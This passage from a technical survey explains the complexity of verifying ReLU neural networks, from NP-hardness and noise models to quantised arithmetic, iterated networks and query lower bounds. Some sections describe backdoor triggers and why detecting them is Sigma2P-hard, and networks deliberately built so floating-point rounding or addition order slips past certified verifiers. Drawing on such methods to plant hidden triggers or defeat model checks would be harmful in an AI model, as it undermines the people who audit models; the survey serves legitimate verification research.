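Earlier proofs needed larger networks or more outputs. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a complete verifier, meaning a program that, given enough time, either proves a property or returns an input that violates it. Froese, Grillo and Skutella write in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer but more outputs than inputs. They add that Lily Weng and colleagues (2018) proved hardness for a single output, but with no limit on the number of layers. Soltanalian also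 credits Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021) with a hardness proof for highly restricted shallow networks.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved hardness for one hidden layer and one output together. They use a graph whose edges carry positive or negative whole numbers as weights. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges that run between the groups. Deciding whether some cut has positive weight is NP-complete. Their network has one input per node and two units per edge, and it outputs

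φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ·(ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)) = Σ wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

When the inputs are 1 for the nodes in one group and 0 for those in the other, φ equals the weight of the cut. For example, in a graph with three nodes and weights of 3 on edge 1–2, −1 on edge 1–3 and −4 on edge 2–3, separating node 1 from the others gives φ(1, 0, 0) = 3 − 1 = 2.

Fractional inputs don't help here either, but for a different reason. At (1, 0, 0.4) the output is 3 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 0.8. Each threshold between 0 and 1 splits the nodes into those with values above it and those with values below it. Thresholds below 0.4 separate node 2 from the others, a cut of weight −1, and thresholds from 0.4 to 1 separate node 1 from the others, a cut of weight 2. The output equals the average cut weight over all thresholds, 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, so it can be positive only if at least one cut has positive weight.

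The network adds no constants, so halving an input halves its output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Froese, Grillo and Skutella can move this behaviour from the origin to any other input by adding constants to the units. The problem is therefore hard for every allowed set with some interior, however small, and shrinking an attacker's budget ε does not make the worst network any easier to check. They also note that a 2021 result in computational geometry by Adrian Kulmburg and Matthias Althoff already implies the hardness of this case.

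### Few inputs and many layers

Both constructions use many inputs, so the problem might become easy when there are few. This possibility has some practical relevance, because researchers often assume that high-dimensional data such as photographs lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) determined how much a low dimension can help.

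Their algorithm lists all the linear regions and solves one linear program on each. With d inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary (a line if d is 2, a plane if d is 3). The layer's n boundaries divide the space into at most about n^d pieces. The next layer's inputs are linear on each piece, so its n units divide that piece into at most about n^d smaller ones. If the network has ℓ layers including the output layer, ℓ − 1 of them divide the space, so there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. The running time is this number times a polynomial in the size of the network.

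For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, the bound is 100^(2d). Suppose that a computer handles 1,000 regions per second.

| Number of inputs d | Regions, up to about | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 10⁸ | 28 hours |
| 3 | 10¹² | 32 years |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 3 billion years |

If the number of layers and the number of inputs, d, are fixed, this is polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. An algorithm that took, say, 2^d·N³ steps on a network described by N bits would be far better, because extra inputs would multiply the running time without raising the exponent of N. Froese and colleagues show that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no such algorithm exists, even for one hidden layer, because the exponent of N must grow at least in proportion to d. This hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that 3-SAT with v variables needs time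 exponential in v.

The proof has to encode a hard problem in very few inputs, so it can't use a separate coordinate for each logical variable. Froese and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains one node of each colour such that all k are connected to each other. Their network has only k inputs, one for each colour. Each node is labelled with a whole number, and an input selects a node of its colour by taking the value of that node's label.

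The network scores the selection with two kinds of spike, each made of three units. A node spike rises to 1 when an input equals the label of a node of the right colour. An edge spike rises to 1 when the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the labels of an edge's two nodes. The labels come from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum, so a sum identifies its edge.

Suppose there are two colours, with red nodes labelled 1 and 2, blue nodes labelled 4 and 8, and edges connecting 1 with 8 and 2 with 4. The input (1, 8) triggers two node spikes and the edge spike for the sum 9, for a total of 3. The input (1, 4) triggers only the two node spikes, for a total of 2, because no edge has the sum 5. The input (1.5, 4.5) triggers only the edge spike for the sum 6, for a total of 1, because neither coordinate is a node label.

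For k colours, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the connected group exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. With ten colours, that means 55 or at most 54. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, finding such a group takes time with an exponent proportional to k. The network has k inputs, so the same exponent applies to the network problem. Searching a low-dimensional box can still be hard because a single real-valued coordinate can encode any one of thousands of nodes.

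Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one input, if there is no limit on the number of layers. In their network, each digit of the input selects a variable. For example, if the network must select three of ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, the input 472 selects variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer finds the leading digit by counting how many of the values 100, 200, …, 900 the input has reached. The network then subtracts 400 and passes 72 to the second layer, which extracts the 7, and so on. Later layers evaluate a logical formula on the selected variables.

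Froese and colleagues also show that, under the same hypothesis, no algorithm can replace the product of depth and dimension in the exponent with their sum. Their result doesn't rule out a smaller constant in the exponent, and nobody knows whether an algorithm for one hidden layer could take n^(cd) steps with c below 1. If a similar saving were possible for the network in the table, halving the exponent would cut the last row from three billion years to about four months, so an algorithm that is "essentially optimal" in their sense could still leave room for a large practical gain.

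### Approximate answers

A certified bound (a proved upper limit on the worst-case output) can replace the exact maximum, but good bounds are also hard to compute in the worst case.

Froese and colleagues show that approximating the maximum of a network's output over a box within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They construct networks for which it is hard to decide whether the maximum is positive, and even an estimate within a factor of a million would show whether it is. The result depends on where zero lies, because adding a constant to the output changes the ratios between output values but not the search for the largest one.

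The clause construction gives a more robust result, in which the maximum is far from zero. Soltanalian uses a theorem by Johan Håstad (2001), which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment makes more than 9/10 of the clauses true. The corresponding networks have a maximum of m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others. A polynomial-time program whose certified bounds were always less than 10% above the true maximum could therefore exist only if P = NP. Håstad's theorem holds for any fraction above 7/8, but not for lower ones. If each clause has three different variables, a random corner makes each clause true with probability 7/8, so random guessing averages at least 7/8 of the maximum. For the formula with all eight patterns of negation, 7/8 is also the largest fraction of clauses that any corner can make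 true.

The Lipschitz constant, which also gives a bound, is no easier to compute. An earlier result showed that computing it exactly is NP-hard for one hidden layer when input changes are measured in the 2-norm. Froese and colleagues extend this to the max-norm, the 1-norm and all the norms between them. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard. The argument takes a network for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and passes that output through one more ReLU unit. The new network's Lipschitz constant is 0 if the original output is never positive, because the new network is then constant, and above 0 if the original output is positive somewhere, because the new network then has a slope somewhere.

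The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for some restricted networks. In an input-convex network, all the weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. For these networks, Froese and colleagues compute the constant in polynomial time if the 1-norm measures changes in the input, and in 2^d times polynomial time for the max-norm, where d is the number of inputs. When an input-convex network has only one hidden layer, a randomised method approximates the constant in any norm, and its running time no longer includes the number of units raised to a power that grows with d. Approximation therefore helps for these networks, although the running time still grows quickly with d.

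A third quantity is the smallest adversarial distance, which is the distance from a given input to the nearest one on which the network fails. Computing it exactly is at least as hard as the decision problem, because comparing the distance with ε determines whether the ball of radius ε contains an adversarial input. The cut network shows that approximating it is also hard. Suppose the given input is the origin, where the network outputs 0, and any output above 1 counts as a failure. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, and the network fails on an input just over 1 from the origin in the max-norm. If no cut has positive weight, the network never fails, so even a very rough estimate of the distance would have to separate the two cases. Froese, Grillo and Skutella also report that Weng and colleagues had proved an inapproximability result for verifying deep networks with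 one output.

### Random noise in the weights

Hard instances might depend on exact coincidences, such as weights that cancel perfectly. Real weights come from noisy training, and a small random disturbance could destroy the coincidences. Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis showed that such disturbances remove the hardness of worst-case instances for the simplex method. Soltanalian asks whether the same is true for verification.

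In this model an adversary chooses a network, and then every weight and constant receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each noisy value is then rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to the range from −2 to 2. The noise does not change the box or the threshold. A complete verifier must be correct on every noisy network, but only its expected running time has to be polynomial.

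The simplest version of the clause construction would fail when the parameters are noisy. One unsatisfied clause lowers the maximum by 1/3 however large the formula is, while a network with m clauses has up to 14m + 4 noisy parameters, whose combined effect can grow in proportion to m. Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's theorem again. The maximum is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10, and a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side, which also grows in proportion to m.

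The last step compares the margin with the noise. Soltanalian bounds how far each parameter can move the output at any point of the cube, and the bounds add up to at most 23m. At σ = 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, the average size of the noise in one parameter is about 0.0004. The noise therefore moves the output by at most about 0.009m on average, which is less than the margin of about 0.017m. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% because every formula in the proof has at least 64 clauses.

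A fast verifier for noisy networks would then give a fast randomised program for 3-SAT. The program translates the formula, adds the noise itself, runs the verifier with a time limit and reports the verifier's answer. It would be right with probability above 2/3. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with this reliability. So the verifier can't exist unless BPP contains all of NP, which most researchers think is false.

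Soltanalian illustrates the role of the margin using copies of the 32-unit block for all eight patterns of negation, each with its own three inputs. In one version every copy is unsatisfiable, and in the other only one is. For each version, Soltanalian measured the noise level at which the proof's bound still guarantees the right answer in half of the trials. As the number of copies rose from 1 to 128, this level fell only from 0.00115 to 0.00113 when every copy was unsatisfiable, but from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 when only one was.

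This result deserves more caution than the others in this section. It comes from a July 2026 technical report by a single author, Soltanalian, who acknowledges that language models contributed substantially to exploring the proof and drafting the text. The formula (m − u)/3 is short enough to check by hand, but the noise theorem depends on a longer chain of estimates. The noise is also small, about 0.15% of the smallest weight the clauses need, and the theorem does not rule out that larger noise could make verification easy. Soltanalian describes the constant as conservative.

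### The networks that training produces

These theorems all concern the worst network of a given size. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, but the hard networks in the proofs were built to encode formulas and graphs rather than trained. The theorems also don't establish how long the search takes on any single network, because they describe how running time grows across an infinite family of networks.

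Several properties would make a trained network easier to verify. If raising any input coordinate can never lower the output, the maximum over a box is at its upper corner, so one forward pass finds it. Over a small ball, many units may be always active or always inactive, and only the remaining units add to the number of activation patterns. If 20 units remain, there are at most 2²⁰ patterns, about a million, even if the network has many thousands of units. Soltanalian lists both properties, along with any safety margins that training might create, among the cases that the noise theorem leaves open.

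Froese and colleagues are less hopeful about finding a general condition. Sparse connections and small weights are not enough, because their own networks with one hidden layer have both. The assumption would have to keep the linear regions few and easy to list, and they say it is unclear which assumption would be natural or whether networks trained on real data satisfy it. They suggest training networks in ways that guarantee efficient verification, or using special designs such as input-convex networks. Soltanalian notes that the algorithms keep improving in competitions that compare verifiers on actual networks, but that the difficulty varies greatly between benchmarks.

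## Proofs for other questions, other arithmetic and repeated networks

The hardness proofs above are about finding one bad input to a network that has fixed weights, uses exact arithmetic and runs once. Changing any of these conditions can put the problem in a different complexity class, sometimes an easier one.

### "Exists" and "for all"

A short formula can describe everything that a ReLU network with fixed weights computes. For each unit, the formula joins the "active" and "inactive" conditions from the activation-pattern check with "or". These conditions contain only additions, comparisons and multiplications by constants. We ask a question about the network by putting "there exists" or "for all" in front of the formula's variables. Wurm (2026) points out in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that a 1985 theorem by Eduardo Sontag then gives an upper limit on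 the question's complexity. The limit depends only on which phrase comes first and how often the two alternate.

"There exists an allowed input on which the network fails" belongs to NP, and "for all allowed inputs, the network is correct" belongs to coNP. Neither statement alternates between "there exists" and "for all". With one alternation, the class Σ₂P contains problems of the form "there exists a p such that for all x a condition holds", where p and x are short and a program can check the condition in polynomial time. Π₂P contains the problems in which "for all" comes first. Further alternations lead to higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and most researchers believe that every level is larger than the one below.

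Regulators may require that a credit-risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. Checking this means comparing two runs of the network, for all x and all x′ that differ from x only by an increase in one coordinate. Two "for all"s in a row count as one, so the problem is still in coNP. It is also coNP-hard. The proof uses a network v(z), built from a logical formula, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is positive somewhere only if the formula is satisfiable. A new network takes an extra input t between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(v(z) − t). If v is 0 everywhere, the new output is always 0 and never falls. If v(z) = c > 0 at some z, raising t from 0 to c lowers the output from c to 0.

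Confirming that an arbitrary network has this property is therefore as hard as verification, so the earlier shortcut of testing only the upper corner of the box is mainly useful when the network's design guarantees the property.

A backdoored network behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, and then gives the label j that the attacker chose, whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a network has a backdoor involves alternating quantifiers, since the question is whether there exists a patch such that all images carrying it receive label j. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂P-complete for quantised patches, in which every pixel takes a value from a finite list.

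The proof uses a network with two output scores. When every input is 0 or 1, the first score is the number of true clauses in a formula with m clauses, and the second is always m − 1/2. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, and the rest of the image sets the others. The network therefore outputs label 2 on every image with the patch exactly when the patch makes the formula impossible to satisfy. For the formula "(u or v) and (u or not v)", the patch u = 0 is a trigger, because only one clause is true whatever v is, so the first score is 1 and the second is 3/2. The patch u = 1 makes both clauses true, so it isn't a trigger.

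Fractional inputs never helped in the earlier clause construction, because the searcher wanted a high score. They can help whoever chooses the patch, who wants a low score. At u = 1/2, this network gives both "u" and "not u" the value 0. The formula "u or not u" is true for u = 0 and for u = 1, so neither value is a trigger, but at u = 1/2 the count is 0 and the network outputs label 2. A search over continuous values would therefore report a backdoor that no permitted patch can produce. Wurm suggests, but has not tested, that this may be why some detection programs reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. Nobody knows whether the continuous problem is also Σ₂P-hard.

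Because the quantised problem is Σ₂P-complete, no program can solve it in polynomial time, even if it can call a verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Existing detectors search heuristically over candidate triggers and test each one, and in the worst case the search over triggers is unavoidable. This result concerns the hardest networks, unlike the cryptographic constructions of backdoors that no efficient program can detect.

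The opposite order, in which for every allowed input there exists a nearby input with a different label, describes a network that is robust nowhere. An attack that succeeds on every test image suggests that a network has this property, but proving it for the whole allowed set is a problem in Π₂P. Whether this problem is also Π₂P-hard is unknown.

### Unknown weights

So far the weights have been constants, but in practice they can vary, because a memory fault may flip a bit and analog chips reproduce every weight only approximately. Suppose each weight may lie anywhere in its own interval, and we ask whether some combination of weights and input leads to a forbidden output. An unknown weight then multiplies an unknown value from the previous layer, so the formula contains products of unknowns and Sontag's theorem no longer applies. We therefore can't use it to place the problem in NP, even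 though both quantifiers are "there exists".

The class for such problems is ∃ℝ, the "existential theory of the reals". It contains every problem that a program can translate in polynomial time into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, but nobody has proved that it is larger.

Wurm shows that the weight problem is ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, although verifying such a network with known weights is in P. A small case shows how products arise:

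1. Fix the network's only input at 1. Two edges with unknown weights a and b, each between 1/2 and 2, then produce the values a and b.
2. Use a third unknown weight q on two edges, one from the input and one from the unit with value a. They produce q and q·a.
3. Define the forbidden output by the linear conditions q = b, q·a = 1 and a + a = b, where q·a is simply the value of one unit.

Together the conditions require 2a² = 1, so the only fault that leads to the forbidden output has a = 1/√2 and b = √2. If a linear system with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a short rational one, which is why activation patterns work as certificates for ordinary verification. Here the only solution is irrational, and larger systems of this kind can encode any problem in ∃ℝ.

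The problem remains hard under tighter manufacturing tolerances, when the intervals shrink as a fixed power of the number of weights. The proof needs a weight that appears on two edges, as weights do in networks that apply one small filter across an image. The complexity is open if every weight appears only once or if only one weight is faulty. Unless ∃ℝ equals NP, the new problem has no polynomial-size encoding for verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear constraints with yes-or-no variables.

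In Soltanalian's noise model chance picks the weights before the verifier starts, whereas here an adversary picks them as part of the question.

Training for robustness asks whether there exist weights that make all allowed inputs safe, so it combines unknown weights with an alternation of quantifiers. Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi proved in 2023 that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-hard, while finding robust weights is Σ₂P-hard. The defender's task is a level above the attacker's in the worst case because the weights must withstand every allowed input, whereas an attack needs only one input that works. A related problem is to repair a network by changing a limited number of weights. Wurm places it in Σ₂P if the weights come from a finite grid, but with continuous weights he can only place it one level above ∃ℝ.

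Wurm's paper is dated 25 September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. He reports that a language model proposed some of the problem definitions and drafted arguments, and that he checked every proof himself.

### A restriction that makes the problem easy

A binarised network replaces the ReLU with a sign function, so each hidden unit outputs only +1 or −1. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) studies an adversary who covers a rectangular window of the image. If every covered pixel can take its own value, finding a window and values that change the label is NP-complete. If all covered pixels must share one colour, the problem is in P.

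For a fixed window position, the weighted sum of each unit in the first hidden layer is m·c + q, where c is the colour and m and q are constants. Its sign changes at most once, at the breakpoint c = −q/m. If the layer has N units, their breakpoints split the colours into at most N + 1 intervals. Every first-layer output is constant within an interval, so the outputs of later layers are too. A program therefore need only try the breakpoints and one colour inside each interval. Goyal and Dutta's procedure tries the breakpoints and one colour below the lowest, so it can miss a unit that switches just above its breakpoint. Trying a colour inside every interval fixes this and keeps the running time polynomial.

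A 5 × 5 window has 576 possible positions in a 28 × 28 image. With 1,000 units in the first layer, each position requires trying at most 2,001 colours, so the full search takes at most about 1.15 million forward passes.

Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard for deep ReLU networks even with one input. A ReLU unit in a later layer receives sums that still vary with c inside an interval, so it can create new breakpoints, and their number can grow exponentially with depth. The sign function prevents this by keeping only the sign of each sum.

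### Rounded numbers

Computers usually replace exact fractions with numbers of limited length. In fixed-point arithmetic, every number is a whole number divided by the same power of 2, so the representable values are evenly spaced. A floating-point number also has an exponent, so the representable values are closely spaced near zero and further apart when they are large. Quantisation means running a network with short numbers, often 8 bits long, to save time and energy.

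Rounding leaves only finitely many inputs, but this doesn't make the search easy. The standard translation from logical formulas uses only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1, which any ordinary format represents exactly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the problem remains NP-complete in both kinds of arithmetic if the specification consists of linear inequalities.

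An earlier result seemed to conflict with this. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on running time. It contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, and most researchers believe it is larger.

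The proof uses a bit-vector specification, which can refer to individual bits, for example to require that the last bit of the output be 0. The proof starts from logical formulas in which "for all" and "there exists" may alternate any number of times. If such a formula is true, each "there exists" variable has a table that lists its value for every combination of the "for all" variables. With 30 "for all" variables, a table can have 2³⁰ entries, over a billion. A single number with 2³⁰ bits can store the table, and writing that bit length in binary takes only 31 digits. The network and its specification then check all the entries at once.

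Henzinger and colleagues conclude that the additional hardness comes from the quantised network, because testing the satisfiability of a bit-vector formula without a network is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues instead attribute it to the richer specification language. But their classification shows that the additional hardness also requires the length of the numbers to be a separate part of the input, written in binary.

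| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, length given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, precision given separately, exponent length constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point, both lengths given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

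NEXP, in the last row, is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time. The certificate may be exponentially long. NEXP is known to be strictly larger than NP.

The upper limit for fixed-point numbers comes from a program that reads all the numbers one bit at a time, starting at the lowest, and stores little more than the carries. Adding two floating-point numbers first requires shifting one of them until the exponents match. If the exponents can be very long, the shift may be exponentially large, and this program would have to store all the bits in between. It is an open question whether some other method stays within polynomial memory. The PSPACE-hardness proof depends on numbers that are exponentially longer than their description, so it does not show that verifying an 8-bit network is PSPACE-hard.

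### Proofs that fail for the running program

A correct proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the program that runs. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this on small image classifiers with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened each image until the verifier only just certified it, found the point in the ball where the correct label's lead was smallest, and randomly changed that point by at most 0.0000002. The attack succeeded if the program gave a wrong label inside the certified ball.

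Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two collections with five ways of carrying out the network's convolutions (the step that applies a filter across an image), which made 320 cases. They found a wrong label in 82 of them: 16 of 160 for handwritten digits and 66 of 160 for small colour photographs. The fastest convolution method, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82. The images were chosen to be borderline, so the figures don't estimate how often an ordinary certified image fails. They do show that a certificate from this verifier doesn't guarantee safety against someone who looks for its errors. Certifying a slightly larger ball could allow for the rounding error, but without a proved limit on that error, nobody knows how much larger the ball has to be.

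Some verifiers allow for rounding by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and rounding the limits outwards, so that the exact value always lies between them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this protects a claim about the exact network but can still fail for the deployed one, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order of addition depends on the graphics processor and software library, and may even change between runs.

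Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision of the arithmetic or on the order of addition. One of them classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten caught the easiest order-dependent network but missed the precision-dependent one and the hardest order-dependent one. The hardest order-dependent network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments they tried, though some order of addition does make it misbehave.

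These networks were built to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show that training without that aim produces such large differences. The experiment matters most to someone who receives a network from a stranger. If the environment always adds numbers in the same known order, limits calculated in that order and precision are valid for the deployed program. If the order is unknown, a verifier has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the one with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

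### Running the same network again and again

A vehicle's controller acts on the world, and the result becomes its next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) studies a simple version of this loop, x_{k+1} = N(x_k), where N is a ReLU network with at most four units in each layer and the state x is a point in the cube [0,1]⁴. Given a starting box, a target box and a limit T, the problem is to decide whether some point in the starting box reaches the target box within T steps.

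| Time limit T | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written in unary, as T marks | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

A limit of a million steps takes a million symbols to write in unary, so simulating the loop takes time polynomial in the length of the input. The same limit takes only 20 digits in binary, so the simulation can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the correct answer in every case. Without a limit on the number of steps, a program that follows the right starting point will eventually confirm a "yes", but it may run forever if the answer is "no".

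The proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. To fit the whole tape into one coordinate, Bournez and colleagues use an older encoding that writes it as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the gap lets a ReLU network distinguish them. Binary fractions would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number in base 2, and because the first digit jumps at 1/2, which no continuous function can reproduce. To move along the tape, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit, which turns 55/64 into 7/16, the code for 0, 1.

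Each such move also multiplies any error by 4, so an approximate imitation would need more precision for every additional step. A fixed network could not sustain it indefinitely.

The remaining obstacle is the starting box. Valid tapes form a scattered set of points, and between any two of them lie numbers with a forbidden digit. For example, 0.6 begins with the digit 2. From such a point the network might reach the target even though no run of the machine does, and the translation would give a false "yes". The network cannot first move every point of the box to a valid code without turning all inputs into the same tape, because a continuous function maps the connected box to a connected set, and the only connected sets of valid codes are single points.

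Bournez and colleagues let the network detect invalid points instead of correcting them. Two coordinates hold the tape and the machine's state, a third is for scratch work, and the fourth is a flag that starts at 0. Before reading a digit from a coordinate x, the network measures the distance from 4x to the nearer of the intervals [1, 2] and [3, 4]. This distance is 0.4 for x = 0.6 and 0 for a valid code. The network then sets the flag to the larger of this distance and the flag's current value, so the flag never decreases. Since the target box requires a flag of exactly 0, a starting point is excluded as soon as the network reads a forbidden digit. Forbidden digits that the network never reads don't affect the run.

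Even approximating the loop's lowest possible output to within less than 1/4 is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable, depending on which of the three time limits applies. Narrow layers don't make verification easier either, because the computation needed depends on the number of steps. Unrolling a limited number of steps gives an ordinary deep network with four units per layer, and verifying such networks is also NP-complete.

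With smooth functions such as tanh in place of ReLU, it is not known whether any program can answer all exact questions about the output. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and either answer is acceptable in between. Six units per layer, two more than with ReLU, are then enough for NP-completeness, whether the network runs once or repeatedly up to a limit written in unary. The two extra units approximate the ReLU. If the limit is written in binary, this argument needs too much precision, and the complexity is still open.

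All these machines depend on the multiplication by 4, which moves nearby points farther apart. Bournez and colleagues believe loops that never increase the distance between two points would be easier to check over a limited time, but they have not proved it.

### From all networks to one network

Agarwal (2026) examines whether theorems of this kind imply that nobody can certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend. The theorems alone don't imply this. Undecidability means that every verifier gives a wrong answer or no answer for some network, but it doesn't follow that alignment is impossible to prove for any particular network.

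If a loop halves all four coordinates at each step and starts from a point whose coordinates are at most 1/2, it never reaches the region where the first coordinate is at least 3/4, because halving keeps every coordinate at or below 1/2. This proof covers any number of steps and every starting point in the box, even though the general problem is undecidable for the class of loops that includes this one.

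A narrower form of the pessimistic claim is correct. For any set of axioms that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can check, some network never reaches the target from some starting point, but the axioms cannot prove it. Otherwise, a program could settle every case by running the network while searching through all proofs, which no program can do. Similarly, if NP and coNP differ, some safe networks have no short safety proof. Neither result shows that the networks people will want to use lack such proofs, and a developer can choose a design because it comes with one. An auditor who must check any network submitted has no such choice, and so needs a verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown".

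A proof of alignment also needs an exact statement of the property to be proved. Every theorem in this section starts from a formal specification, such as a box or a list of inequalities. No one has written a specification that says what it means for a system to pursue its makers' goals, and a faster verifier would not provide one.

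## Query-counting proofs for networks known only by their outputs

The hardness proofs so far concern verifiers that can read every weight, and they rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Often a tester can't read the weights, for example when a company lets customers submit inputs to a model but keeps its weights secret. The difficulty of a test is then measured by the number of queries it needs. Lower bounds on this number require no such assumptions, and they hold even for a tester with unlimited computing power.

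### The adversary argument

Suppose a list contains n hidden bits, and an algorithm that reads one bit at a time must decide whether any of them is 1. An opponent supplies the bits and doesn't have to choose the list in advance, but the answers must always match at least one possible list. The opponent answers 0 every time. After n − 1 queries, the list could be all zeros or could have a single 1 in the unread place. An algorithm that stops now is wrong about one of these lists, so a correct algorithm needs n queries in the worst case.

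Deciding late gives the opponent no unfair advantage. A deterministic algorithm makes the same queries whenever it gets the same answers, so the opponent could work out beforehand which place the algorithm would read last and put the 1 there. Choosing queries at random helps only a little. If the 1 is in a random place, an algorithm that reads q of the n bits finds it with probability q/n, so it has to read half the list for an even chance.

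For continuous inputs, a function f on the cube [0,1]^d replaces the list. Without some restriction on f, no finite number of queries would be enough, because f could jump at a single point that nobody had checked. Suppose, then, that the tester knows that f has Lipschitz constant L in the max-norm, and wants to rule out that f reaches the height ε anywhere. The opponent again answers 0 every time, and keeps in reserve a bump centred at some point y:

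b(x) = max(0, ε − L·‖x − y‖),

where ‖x − y‖ is the max-norm distance. The bump has height ε at y and falls to 0 at a distance of ε/L. A query at x detects it only if y is less than ε/L away, so each answer of 0 rules out only the centres inside a cube of side 2ε/L. The volume of this cube is (2ε/L)^d, and the whole input space has volume 1. Fewer than

(L/2ε)^d

queries therefore leave some centre uncovered, and the opponent places the bump there. If L/2ε is a whole number, a regular grid with exactly this many queries is enough to show that f never exceeds ε, so the bound is as high as it can be.

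With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, L/2ε is 5. A function of two variables needs 25 queries, and a function of ten variables needs about 10 million. A function of the 784 pixels in a small image needs 5⁷⁸⁴ queries, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

A smaller allowed set helps only if it is small enough relative to the function's maximum slope, L. In a max-norm ball of radius 0.1, a function with L = 1 that is 0 at the centre can't exceed 0.1, so one query settles the question. With L = 2, the bumps are half as wide, and the bound for 784 pixels rises to 2⁷⁸⁴ queries, about 10²³⁶.

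Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin used opponents of this kind, known as resisting oracles, to prove limits on optimisation methods in *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization* (1983). In *Information-Based Complexity* (1988), Joseph Traub, Grzegorz Wasilkowski and Henryk Woźniakowski developed a general theory of problems in which the input is a function and a program can obtain only finitely many of the function's values. The theory studies how small the program's error can be when many different functions fit the same values.

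### Choosing the function and choosing the input

Definitions of robustness fix the network and let the adversary choose an input, whereas in these proofs the adversary chooses the function. The centre of the function's bump is an adversarial input that the tester's queries missed. The bound therefore means that for every testing method with too few queries, some network has an adversarial input that the method overlooks, but it doesn't imply that any particular network has one.

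An attacker who can only submit queries has no advantage over the tester, because a bump that takes 10⁵⁴⁸ queries to rule out is also infeasible to find by trial and error. But someone who planted the bump knows y and needs only one query.

A ReLU network can compute a similar bump with 3d + 1 units. Three units per coordinate make a spike that rises to 1 at yᵢ, and one more unit adds the d spikes, subtracts d − 1 and cuts off negative values. The output is positive only where every spike is positive. A white-box tester who knew this design could read y from the constants in the first layer. The query bound therefore depends on the weights being hidden, whereas the hardness proofs concern how much computation a tester needs when the weights are known.

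### Reconstructing a network from its outputs

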